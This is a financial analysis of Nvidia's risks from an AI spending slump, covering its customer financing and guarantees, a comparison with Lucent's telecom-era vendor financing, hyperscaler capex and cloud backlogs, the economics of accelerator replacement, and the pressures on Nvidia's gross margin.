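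The lost orders would probably hurt Nvidia most. If its shareholdings halved in value, it would lose about $50 billion. That is less than two-thirds of its third-quarter operating income, and the loss would not reduce operating income. The capacity agreements would cost it at most $8 billion in the worst year, before any resale. The Ohio cap is about $5 billion a year if spread evenly over twenty years, although payments after a real default could vary more from year to year.

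By comparison, the $185 billion of sales to supported labs would produce about $124 billion of operating income at the third-quarter margin. If those labs halved their orders and Nvidia's costs fell in proportion, its operating income would fall by $62 billion in one year.

The harm to Nvidia would also depend on when a slump came. A slump in 2027 would immediately reduce the value of the shares but trigger few of the other obligations. If it came after fiscal 2029, the guarantees, leases and capacity agreements would all be in effect, and Nvidia might have to meet them from a much lower income than it has now.

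### Lucent and Nortel

Critics of what they call "circular financing" often point to the telecom boom of the late 1990s. A 1996 law opened American local telephone markets to competition, and dozens of new carriers borrowed money to build networks. The equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent carriers money to buy their products.

By September 2000, Lucent had committed about $8.1 billion to lending to customers or guaranteeing their debts, according to its annual report, which was more than a quarter of its annual revenue. Nortel had promised roughly $3 billion, about a tenth of its revenue, and had lent less than half of what it had promised.

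One of Lucent's borrowers was Winstar, which offered businesses wireless connections to the telephone network. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to advance it more money. In 2009 a US appeals court upheld findings that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment well before Winstar needed it. The purchases helped Lucent meet its revenue targets.

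Winstar was one of many new carriers that could neither repay their suppliers nor order more once investors stopped funding them. Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans over fiscal 2001 and 2002. Its revenue fell from about $29 billion in fiscal 2000 to $21 billion in 2001 and $12 billion in 2002, and it had net losses of about $28 billion over the last two years. Nortel's revenue fell from about $30 billion in 2000 to $17.5 billion in 2001, when it lost $27 billion, mostly from writing down companies it had bought.

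Unpaid customer loans thus accounted for only about an eighth of Lucent's losses. The collapse in sales did far more damage, and the loans had made earlier sales look stronger than they were. Lost orders would also cost Nvidia more than its support for customers, according to the estimates.

Nvidia's promises on behalf of customers come to about $174 billion, or 41% of its expected revenue for fiscal 2027, compared with 28% at Lucent. This total uses the October figure for guarantees and the July figures for capacity agreements and leases. The shares Nvidia holds or has promised to buy would add another $124 billion.

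Nvidia's profit is much larger relative to its promises than Lucent's was, though. If Nvidia meets its fourth-quarter forecast, its operating income for fiscal 2027 will be about $277 billion, more than one and a half times those promises. Lucent's operations brought in little or no cash in 2000, so it could not comfortably absorb even a few billion dollars of bad loans. Nvidia's promises also stretch over many years, while Lucent's borrowers failed within about two.

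The form of support also differs. Lucent's loans added to the debts of carriers that already owed too much, and a carrier that missed a payment could go bankrupt. A lab that sells shares to Nvidia owes no interest on them, so it can survive a bad year more easily. If the lab fails, however, lenders get paid before shareholders, and Nvidia may recover nothing from its stake.

Guarantees are closer to what Lucent did, and they are easy to expand because they require no upfront cash. Nvidia could sign a $105 billion guarantee in August without reducing that quarter's profit or the cash available for buybacks.

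Many of the telecom start-ups built networks before they had customers. The AI labs have fast-growing sales and, by Nvidia's account, use all the computing power they can get. But they spend heavily, and Nvidia acknowledges that they are growing faster than their finances can support. Nvidia's largest customers, the hyperscalers, are stronger than either the start-ups or the labs and mostly pay for their own buildings. Nvidia's business therefore resembles Lucent's most closely in the quarter that comes from supported labs, and much less in the rest.

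### Nvidia's reply

Kress raised the charge herself in August, saying that "some will call this circular financing" but that Nvidia sees it differently. She described the labs as "once-in-a-generation companies" with proven technology and soaring use. Nvidia expects them to become the largest technology companies in history, and it expects excellent returns from its shares in them and from the business they bring.

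She also argued that the risk is limited because independent investors judge each neocloud project on its merits and Nvidia makes no loans. She described its hardware as "fungible", meaning that any customer can use it for almost any AI model, so if one customer fails, another can take over the machines. The nearly $50 billion invested in labs was, she said, a small fraction of the free cash flow Nvidia expected over the same period. The remaining three-quarters or so of its computing products would go to investment-grade customers or to companies backed by one.

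An independent lender's willingness to finance a data centre is real evidence of demand if the lender takes the main risk itself, as when a fund lends with no help from Nvidia and expects to be repaid from rents. It is weaker evidence when Nvidia has promised a minimum income. Kress said this promise gives lenders the confidence to finance neocloud projects, so their decision to lend reflects Nvidia's creditworthiness as well as the projects' prospects.

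Whether Nvidia's investments in labs are a small fraction of its cash flow depends on the period. In the first half of fiscal 2027, its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) was about $70 billion. It spent $42.4 billion, or 61% of that, on shares, though not all of them were in labs. Over several years at the current level of profit, the fraction could well be small. The likely yearly payments on its guarantees and capacity agreements are also a small fraction of yearly cash flow, assuming that cash flow lasts.

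There is a better argument that Nvidia isn't creating its own demand. Venture investors put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, around ten times what Nvidia spent on shares. Nvidia also says it can't make enough chips and, if so, it could sell the same chips to other buyers. On this view, its support mostly affects who gets the chips and whether the labs stay with Nvidia.

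A plausible motive for Nvidia's support is to keep the labs as customers. On the same call, an analyst pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both designing custom accelerators, and the Ohio guarantee obliges OpenAI's site to use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively. If Nvidia withdrew its support today, some labs would grow more slowly and some might use more of their own chips, but Nvidia's total sales might barely change because demand exceeds supply. Once supply caught up, withdrawing support would reduce sales more.

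The argument that hardware can be moved to other customers depends on the same condition. Suppose five labs rent 100 racks and other companies are waiting for another 20. If a lab with 15 racks goes bankrupt, the waiting companies take all 15 and the owner loses little more than a few weeks' rent. If instead all five labs need 15% less and the waiting list disappears, 15 racks are again free, but nobody wants them at the old price. Their owners cut rents to attract tenants, and tenants of the other 85 racks ask for the same discount when their contracts end.

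Sites with electricity would keep their value better than the machines inside them, because the sites last for decades and can take new hardware. Accelerators age quickly. Nvidia says Vera Rubin produces tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, at one thirty-fifth of the previous generation's cost. Customers rent both generations during a shortage, but in a glut they would give up the older machines first, which are the ones that lenders to neoclouds would be trying to sell.

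## What could make the buyers cut their orders?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $210 billion on buildings, power equipment and servers in the three months to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. This capital expenditure, or capex, pays for a large part of what Nvidia sells. All four plan to spend more in 2027, but they now have much less cash left over. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined free cash flow for the twelve months to September at $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year before.

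The table uses Fitzgerald's figures, except for Microsoft's quarter, which comes from 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's results.

| | Capex, July to September 2026, $ billion | Change in a year | Company's forecast for the year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +30% | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | 135–145 |

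### Cash and borrowing

Alphabet reported free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion for the quarter, with about $42 billion in cash from operations and capex of $51.4 billion. Amazon and Meta also spent more than they took in. Microsoft still had cash left over, and its *FY27 Q1* results show operating income of $45.9 billion, slightly more than its capex.

None of the four is close to running out of money. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan", and all four have profitable businesses that predate the AI boom. But Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion between them in 2027, which is over $200 billion more than their current operating cash flow. That cash flow is growing, but they will need to borrow unless it grows by as much as their capital spending.

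The buyers already borrow a good deal. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank expects AI companies to need still more outside finance in 2027. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread to others.

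The Bank also puts hyperscalers' total exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. That figure is much larger than their debt because, as EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains, it also includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments in September, plus $152 billion of leases that had not started and similar obligations.

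A company that has promised to buy equipment and electricity for years can't stop suddenly, which supports chip vendors' orders for a while. But if it has to save money, it will cut spending on whatever it has not yet promised to buy, and those cuts will be deeper because the rest of its budget is fixed.

### Two labs behind half the backlog

Cloud companies defend their capex by pointing to their backlog, the value of signed contracts they have not yet fulfilled. In mid-2026 the backlogs of Microsoft, Oracle, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services came to $2.3 trillion. 中财网's *云积压订单飙至2.3万亿 科技巨头AI投资获强支撑* (2026) gives $678 billion for Microsoft and $638 billion for Oracle, and Evans, a cloud-industry commentator, gives $514 billion for Google and $496 billion for Amazon.

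About half of the cloud companies' backlog comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Parekh, in *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*, quotes a report by the technology news site The Information, published when the total was $2 trillion. At that time, Anthropic's plan to spend about $200 billion over five years made up more than 40% of Google's backlog, and the other three cloud companies depended even more on the two labs. OpenAI accounts for roughly half of Oracle's backlog.

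The labs' computing commitments are far larger than their sales. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic. These totals take contracts at face value and include amounts that are only upper limits. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales extended over a full year) was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, according to a Financial Times report cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026). Its commitments are therefore about fifteen times its annualised revenue, though they run for many years.

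Microsoft's accounts suggest that OpenAI spends much of its revenue on computing. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that Microsoft had $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September, including a share of OpenAI's sales. OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was probably no more than $12.5 billion, a quarter of the annualised figure. That would leave at most $2.5 billion for Oracle, the other clouds, salaries and everything else. Investors and lenders must be covering the rest of these costs.

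Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is about an eighth of its computing commitments, so it will have to pay for most of them out of future sales or further fundraising.

The two labs also differ in how easily they could back out. AIStockWire classes $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. The non-cancelable ones include deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft that require Anthropic to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, unless the supplier seriously breaches the contract. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms. Either lab's contracts are worth only what the lab can pay. If a lab ran short of money, its suppliers would probably agree to smaller or later payments, since they would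 get less if it went bankrupt.

A renegotiation of this kind would hurt chip vendors more than one would expect from the figures for cloud revenue. Only 12% of Oracle's backlog falls due within a year, against 30% of Microsoft's. Oracle has yet to buy much of the equipment it needs for the other 88%. If OpenAI asked for less, Oracle could keep renting out the racks it has and not order more.

The backlog also grew less steadily in the latest reports. *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Oracle's backlog reached $664 billion in September. Microsoft's was $677 billion, almost unchanged from three months earlier, even though revenue from its Azure cloud was 48% higher than a year before. Microsoft signed just enough new business to replace what it delivered. One flat quarter doesn't mean much, because a single contract can be worth $250 billion.

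### Why orders can fall while use grows

A company's purchases of accelerators in a year equal the growth in its stock of chips plus replacements for those it retires.

Take a stock of 100 racks, of which the owners replace a fifth each year.

| | Growth of the stock | Stock at start | Racks added | Racks replaced | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60% | 100 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Year 2 | 30% | 160 | 48 | 32 | 80 |
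| Year 3 | 10% | 208 | 20.8 | 41.6 | 62.4 |

In the second year the stock's growth rate halves, but the vendor sells as much as before because the stock is larger. In the third year the stock still grows by 10%, but purchases fall by 22%. The stock would have to grow by about 18% to keep purchases at 80.

The stock has to grow much faster for sales to rise than for sales to stay level. Nvidia forecasts 75% more revenue in fiscal 2028. If purchases in this example rose by the same percentage in the second year, to 140, the stock would have to grow by 67.5%, faster than in the first year. Higher prices per rack would reduce the number of racks needed to reach that total, but buyers would still have to fund it.

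The result depends on how long the machines last. The next table uses the same growth rates and changes only the share of machines that owners replace.

| Service life | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Change from year 2 to year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 93.3 | 101.3 | 90.1 | −11% |
| 5 years | 80.0 | 80.0 | 62.4 | −22% |
| 6 years | 76.7 | 74.7 | 55.5 | −26% |
| 8 years | 72.5 | 68.0 | 46.8 | −31% |

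In this model, a short rack life helps the vendor because replacement guarantees a minimum level of sales. But the model overstates replacement sales for a vendor whose customers have only recently started buying, because owners don't replace a fifth of a fleet each year if most of it is a year or two old. Suppose each rack lasts exactly five years and purchases had been growing by 60% a year for a long time. Then only 6 of the first 100 racks are old enough to retire in year 1, and purchases over the three years are 66, 58 and 37, with a 36% drop in the third year. Today's fleet of AI accelerators is closer to this case, so replacement would do little to offset a slowdown in the next year or two.

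### How long does an accelerator last?

Cloud companies spread the cost of a server over its expected useful life, but their estimates of that life differ. Alphabet generally uses six years. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years.

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued in November 2025 that all these periods were too long. He wrote that Nvidia replaces its products every two or three years, and estimated that the big cloud companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The usual reply is that an accelerator still works after a better one comes out. Owners use new machines to train models and move older ones to lighter work, and Nvidia says that every cloud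 it supplies is using all its Nvidia hardware.

That reply is right about the past few years, but computing was in short supply then. An old rack costs nearly as much to power as a new one and does far less work, so it is worth running only while the price of computing covers its electricity and upkeep. Nobody yet knows how long today's machines will stay in use once customers can choose between old and new ones.

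How long the equipment lasts matters a great deal to buyers. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking, which came to roughly $33 billion in the latest quarter. Depreciated over six years, that quarter's purchases add $5.6 billion a year to its costs. Over three years, they would add $11 billion a year. If Burry is right, owners need to replace machines sooner, which means more orders, but they also earn less on each machine than they expected, so only some would replace them.

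Owners who are short of electricity also have a reason to replace machines that still work. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin does 30 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. An owner with a full data centre and no access to more power could replace old racks with new ones.

### Ordering the same thing twice

During a shortage, a vendor usually rations its products in proportion to orders, so customers order more than they need. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) calls this "shortage gaming".

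Say a cloud company needs 100 racks but expects to get only half of whatever it orders, so it orders 200. If the vendor then doubles its output, the cloud company takes its 100 racks and cancels the rest. The vendor loses half of that customer's orders even though the customer's needs haven't changed.

In AI, the clouds' own customers can also cause duplication. A lab that wants a gigawatt of capacity may negotiate with three clouds, and each may include that gigawatt in the forecast it gives Nvidia. Until the lab signs with one of them, those forecasts can count the same gigawatt up to three times. The lab may also ask for Google's TPUs as an alternative.

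Outright double ordering may be less common now than in ordinary chip shortages. A liquid-cooled rack needs a building with the right pipes and power supply, and Nvidia works with the companies that build these, so it can check whether a customer has somewhere to put the racks. Some customers also pay in advance. But customers lose nothing by inflating their forecasts, and each has a reason to do so.

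### Tighter credit

Lenders are already warier of weaker borrowers. Tunguz reports in *microsoft resells the frontier* that the credit-rating agency S&P cut Oracle to one notch above junk in 2026 and named OpenAI as a central risk. The Bank of England found that lower-rated borrowers linked to AI now pay a larger premium over government bonds. Another downgrade could hurt Oracle badly, because many pension funds and insurers are not allowed to hold junk bonds or can hold only a few.

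A small rise in interest rates would probably not stop many projects. If a gigawatt of capacity costs $60 billion and the developer borrows $48 billion of that, each extra percentage point of interest adds $480 million a year. The $40 billion of Nvidia equipment inside loses nearly $7 billion in value a year if it lasts six years. A developer who expects to earn enough to cover that loss can afford a slightly higher interest rate, but can't go ahead if the lender refuses the loan because it thinks the equipment will last only three years.

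Tighter credit would affect Oracle, the neoclouds and the labs first, and Nvidia's guarantees and investments exist partly to keep credit available to such customers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cites industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost over $5 trillion in five years and that outside investors, mostly lenders, would provide about half. The larger hyperscalers could keep buying chips with their own cash, and might even buy sites cheaply from companies that could not.

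### Disappointing revenue

On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was nearly $50 billion. Investors had been using a figure of about $70 billion. That day CoreWeave's shares fell 8%, Oracle's 6%, AMD's and Broadcom's 5%, and Nvidia's 3%, according to CNBC figures that Cape Fear Advisors collected.

Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its revenue and OpenAI does not, so investors had scaled up OpenAI's figure to compare the two. Still, they had believed OpenAI had $20 billion more revenue than it reported, and they reacted by lowering their valuations of its suppliers, even though OpenAI had not lost any customers.

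Share prices are a poor guide to orders. Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week of November and then recovered part of it, but Nvidia raised its sales forecast that same month. Falling share prices hurt companies more if they need to sell new shares to pay their bills, as most AI labs do.

A lab could get into difficulty while growing fast. If it has revenue of $50 billion, expects $100 billion next year, and signs contracts to match, then revenue of $70 billion leaves it $30 billion short after a year of 40% growth. The Bank of England warns more generally that the hyperscalers' commitments could come under strain if people lower their expectations of future AI revenue. A downturn seems most likely to start this way, because the plans of the labs, the cloud companies and Nvidia all assume several more years of very rapid growth.

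### Cheaper computation

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model nearly as good as the best OpenAI offered the public. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for V3, the model it built R1 on, cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Many investors reasoned that if one lab could train a good model on so few chips, the others had ordered too many. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value.

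Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied by citing the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for the engines. Events so far support Nadella, since Nvidia's quarterly revenue has more than doubled.

The argument holds only if use grows faster than the computation needed for each task falls. If each task needs half as much computation, total computation rises only if people do more than twice as many tasks. So far, use has grown fast enough. Jensen Huang told analysts in August that an AI agent, which plans and carries out work in many steps, needs 15 to 100 times as much computation as a person using a model directly.

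But this may not be true every year or for every service. Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. If it does so mainly by using less computation, people will have to use Muse ten times as much to keep the same machines busy. Such growth is quite possible for a new product, but much harder once most potential users already have it.

Whether savings come from chips or software also affects orders. If a new chip does the same work for less money, customers have to buy it to benefit, whereas more efficient software lets their existing chips do more work, so they can put off the next order. DeepSeek alarmed investors because its savings came from software.

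### Shortages of power and sites

Huang also said companies often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. Late construction has already affected spending. Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, and its latest quarterly capex was $5.5 billion less than analysts had expected.

At about $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt, Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028 implies at least 17 gigawatts of electrical capacity in new or refitted data-centre space in a single year. All the neoclouds that work with Nvidia together expect to have 8 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year before.

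When a data centre is finished late, the customer usually delays its chip order rather than cancelling it. The vendor can still lose the sale, because a customer whose site opens a year late will probably want next year's model. Nvidia could then be left with parts for this year's model.

Microsoft may also have fewer new places to put chips in a few years' time. Its quarterly spending on buildings and other long-lived assets has fallen from about $17 billion to $11 billion in a year. Over the same period, its spending on short-lived equipment, mainly chips, nearly doubled to about $34 billion, rising from about 50% of its capex to 75%. Microsoft may be renting more of its space instead.

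### Pauses for safety

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.

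This is unlikely to have much effect on chip orders. Anthropic must still pay its minimum amounts to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, smaller experiments continue, and customers can still use the existing models. Machines reserved for training could serve customers in the meantime.

A long pause on releases would matter more. Customers pay for better models, and if Anthropic had no better model to sell for a year, its revenue might grow too slowly to pay for the capacity it has ordered. Total demand might hold up, because competitors would take some of those customers and need more computing. But it would fall if governments stopped all the labs at once, or if the labs agreed to stop together. A month before Amodei's announcement, Fitzgerald predicted $1 trillion of capex for 2027, barring "some serious 'pacing' of the AI market".

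### More demand than Nvidia can supply

Nvidia, however, says that demand exceeds what it can supply. In August, Kress said that customers' forecasts "point to our growth doubling next year", which an analyst on the call took to mean growth of 100%. Nvidia forecast growth of only 70% because it could not get enough parts, and it expected supply to keep limiting its growth at least until the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028. Kerravala reports that hyperscalers got Vera Rubin running in about a month, half the time its predecessor took, which suggests that they are not leaving it in warehouses.

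Some of the demand comes from specific plans and commitments. Amazon is due to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and July 2028, and OpenAI's existing and planned commitments total about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems.

This is good evidence that sales will hold up in the near term. If customers want to buy $848 billion of products in fiscal 2028 and Nvidia can deliver only $742 billion, they could cut their plans by an eighth without reducing its sales. Weak demand would make Nvidia's revenue fall short only if many customers cut their plans within about a year.

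It is weaker evidence about the years after that. Forecasts don't commit buyers to a purchase, and those made during a shortage tend to be too high. The forecasts are also not independent, because so many of the clouds' plans depend on the same two labs. And a shortage shows only that demand exceeds supply now, not how much of that demand would remain if OpenAI could not raise its next round of funding.

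Nvidia is also working to end the shortage, and the waiting list gets shorter as it orders more parts. The earlier example of 100 racks shows how quickly a shortage could become a surplus. Suppose that after a first year in which their stock grows by 60%, buyers want to double their purchases from 80 racks to 160, which would enlarge their stock by another 80%. The vendor has arranged enough parts for 140. If the buyers then settle for 60% growth again, they need only 128 racks, and the vendor has parts for 12 more than they want.

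## Why are margins so high, and what would lower them?

A vendor with surplus racks can cut its prices to sell them. Nvidia's gross margin is near 75%, which means it charges about four times what its products cost to make, so it could cut prices a lot before it sold at a loss. The table shows how lower prices would affect the margin if costs stayed the same.

| Price cut | Price | Cost | Gross margin |
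|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $25 | 75% |
| 10% | $90 | $25 | 72% |
| 20% | $80 | $25 | 69% |
| 30% | $70 | $25 | 64% |
| 40% | $60 | $25 | 58% |

When the gross margin is this high, a discount barely lowers it. Nvidia would have to cut its prices by more than a third for the margin to fall to 60%.

Buyers accept these prices partly because they can't get enough accelerators from any vendor. Nvidia's products also do more work per watt, run software that buyers already have, and can be bought as complete systems that work soon after delivery. Weak demand would end the shortage. The other advantages could last, although some are worth less to a buyer with time and electricity to spare.

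### What $40 billion buys

Nvidia measures its sales opportunity in dollars per gigawatt of data-centre capacity. Its executives gave figures in these terms on an earnings call in August, according to FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

| Equipment | Nvidia's revenue opportunity per gigawatt | Change from the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (launched in 2022) | $18 billion | |
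| Blackwell (2024) | $25 billion | +39% |
| Vera Rubin (2026) | $40 billion | +60% |

Jensen Huang compared this with $3 billion to $5 billion for a gigawatt of ordinary computers. He estimated that the full cost of a gigawatt, now $60 billion, was about $30 billion five years ago. If the older figure describes a Hopper site, the cost of everything Nvidia doesn't sell has risen from $12 billion to $20 billion, and Nvidia's share of the total has risen from 60% to 67%.

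Some of the increase comes from selling more kinds of equipment. The $40 billion covers GPUs as well as CPUs, several types of networking and an add-on chip from Nvidia's partner Groq that speeds up responses. Buyers used to get more of this from other companies. The rest of the increase is what buyers pay to get more computing from the same amount of power.

Nvidia's two claims for Vera Rubin, 30 times the work per megawatt and tokens at one thirty-fifth of the cost, are not quite consistent. If a buyer pays 60% more for 30 times the output, the equipment cost per token falls to about one nineteenth. Nvidia presumably measured the two figures on different tasks or at different response speeds, and both are probably best cases.

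But the buyer needs far less than a thirtyfold gain. If the building and power equipment cost $20 billion with either generation, the total cost rises from $45 billion to $60 billion, so Vera Rubin has to do only a third more work per gigawatt to keep the cost of each task the same. Any further gain saves the buyer money or provides extra capacity to rent out.

Revenue per gigawatt can rise while the gross margin falls. A gigawatt of Hopper gave Nvidia a gross profit of $13.5 billion at a margin of 75%. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin would give it $29 billion at 72.5%, the middle of Nvidia's forecast for next year.

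### Why a cheaper chip can cost more

Performance per watt matters so much because a buyer has to pay for the site as well as the chips. If a rival accelerator did 60% as much work per watt as Nvidia's and sold for half the price, a buyer would still need about two-thirds more power to do the same work.

| One gigawatt | Nvidia | Rival at half the price |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $40 billion | $20 billion |
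| Building and power | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Total | $60 billion | $40 billion |
| Work done | 100 units | 60 units |
| Cost per unit of work | $600 million | $667 million |

The rival is half the price of Nvidia but still costs more to use. To match Nvidia on cost, it would have to cut the price of its equipment by 60%, to $16 billion. Including electricity bills, the discount would have to be slightly larger.

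This advantage depends partly on power and sites being scarce. If the buyer already owns a building it can't fill, the building costs the same whichever chips go inside, so the choice depends only on the equipment. The rival then matches Nvidia at $24 billion, a 40% discount. So even a permanent technical lead would support a lower price in a glut.

### Software and complete systems

Most AI programmers learned their trade on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. Their programs use libraries that Nvidia has tuned for each generation of its hardware. Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips need different low-level software, so a company that switches has to adapt its programs, test the results and retrain staff. Its programs may also run more slowly until its engineers find the right settings.

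The cost of switching away from Nvidia's chips depends mostly on how many different programs a company runs, while the savings depend on how much computing it buys. A lab that spends $20 billion a year on computing would save $2 billion by cutting its bill by a tenth, enough to pay hundreds of engineers to adapt a handful of models. For a hospital group that spends $5 million, the same percentage cut would save $500,000, which wouldn't cover a small team. Nvidia's CUDA software therefore protects its prices most among small customers and least among the labs and hyperscalers, which account for most of the spending. AI coding tools may be making it cheaper to adapt programs.

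Complete systems are valuable to a different group of customers, such as ministries and new neoclouds, which often lack the engineers to combine processors, switches and cooling from several suppliers. Kerravala argues that Nvidia's lasting advantage has always been the systems, software and supply chain it has built around its chips, rather than the chips themselves. That is plausible for these customers. Google and Amazon have designed their own data centres and servers for years, so they have less reason to pay for Nvidia's help.

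### Who earns the money from the shortage?

According to 财联社, Colette Kress, now also Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors in November that the rent cloud companies charge for a B300, the newest Blackwell GPU, had risen by more than 60% since its launch. Some customers renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper GPUs paid up to twice the original price.

A company that can rent out old GPUs for twice what it expected would surely pay more for new ones, yet Nvidia hasn't raised its prices enough to clear the waiting list. Nvidia says it charges all customers the same and supplies scarce products first to those with a finished site and the money to pay. It may fear that higher prices would drive large buyers to other chips. Its pricing leaves the cloud companies with some of the extra profit that the shortage creates.

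This gives Nvidia some protection in a mild downturn. A 38% fall in B300 rents would only return them to their level at launch, when companies were already buying the chips eagerly. Rents would probably drop before Nvidia had to cut its prices. The protection is weaker for newer equipment, because a buyer who pays for Vera Rubin today may be counting on today's rents.

The shortage also holds back Nvidia's competitors, because they need many of the same parts. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer, and its rivals can't use the capacity it has reserved. When demand weakens, competitors would find it easier to get parts, and customers would have time to try their chips.

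### The memory squeeze

Nvidia is itself on the wrong side of one shortage. The three companies that make its memory have raised their prices steeply.

In November 2025 Kress said input costs were rising but Nvidia was working to keep its gross margin in the "mid-seventies", as recorded in climateerinvest's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). It did so for three quarters of fiscal 2027. In August 2026 Kress told investors that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in 2027. She forecast that gross margin would reach a low of 71% to 72% in the fourth quarter and be 72% to 73% for fiscal 2028. Price increases already agreed with customers take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which starts around the beginning of February 2027. Huang said Nvidia had been absorbing the higher costs until then, in an interview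 reported by Moriarty (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*.

Nvidia's third-quarter margin was 74.8%, above its forecast of 74%, because the company sold a more profitable mix of products. In the November call, Nvidia kept its fiscal 2028 margin forecast at 72% to 73%.

The size of the planned margin recovery suggests how Nvidia is using its pricing power. A product that sells for $100 and costs $25 has a 75% margin. If the margin drops to 71.5% at the same price, the cost must have risen to $28.50. Nvidia could then do one of the following.

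| | Price | Cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the squeeze | $100 | $25 | $75 | 75% |
| Absorb the higher cost | $100 | $28.50 | $71.50 | 71.5% |
| Add the extra cost to the price | $103.50 | $28.50 | $75 | 72.5% |
| Restore the old margin | $114 | $28.50 | $85.50 | 75% |

Adding only the extra $3.50 to the price gives a margin of 72.5%, the midpoint of Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028. Nvidia would then earn as much on each product as before, so the lower percentage would be harmless. This is a simplification, since the mix of products is also changing. If memory prices rise further, Nvidia will have to raise its prices by more than its costs increase to reach 72.5%.

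Kress also argued that memory is expensive because of the same demand that drives Nvidia's growth. If so, a slump in AI spending would make memory cheaper and offset some of the pressure on Nvidia's margin. But Nvidia would benefit only on memory it had not already bought or agreed to buy at a fixed price.

### Chips designed by the customers

Custom accelerators are the biggest threat to Nvidia's margin, because the companies that have them are also among its largest customers. A hyperscaler that designs its own chip still pays a foundry, a memory maker and usually a design partner such as Broadcom, but it avoids Nvidia's mark-up.

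A company that designs its own AI chips instead of buying them from Nvidia takes on a large fixed cost. If a new chip and its software cost $2 billion to develop, and each chip saves $10,000, the company has to use 200,000 of them to break even, and few companies need that many.

The table gives the scale of the main projects, from the companies' own announcements between October 2025 and April 2026.

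| Custom accelerator | Main users | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU | Google, for its Gemini models, and Anthropic | Up to 1 million chips for Anthropic, with over 1 gigawatt due in 2026 and several more from 2027 |
| Amazon's Trainium | Anthropic and Amazon; OpenAI has agreed to use it | Nearly 500,000 chips in one group of data centres for Anthropic by October 2025; 2 gigawatts promised to OpenAI |
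| OpenAI's own chip, designed with Broadcom | OpenAI | 10 gigawatts planned by the end of 2029 |

Nvidia is still far larger. Its data-centre sales for fiscal 2027 will equip roughly 10 to 16 gigawatts of capacity, at $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders in April 2026 that the company's chip business would have annual sales of about $50 billion if it sold chips the way other chip companies do. That figure, which includes ordinary processors, is about an eighth of what Nvidia expects to sell this fiscal year. Amazon also remains a large buyer of Nvidia's GPUs.

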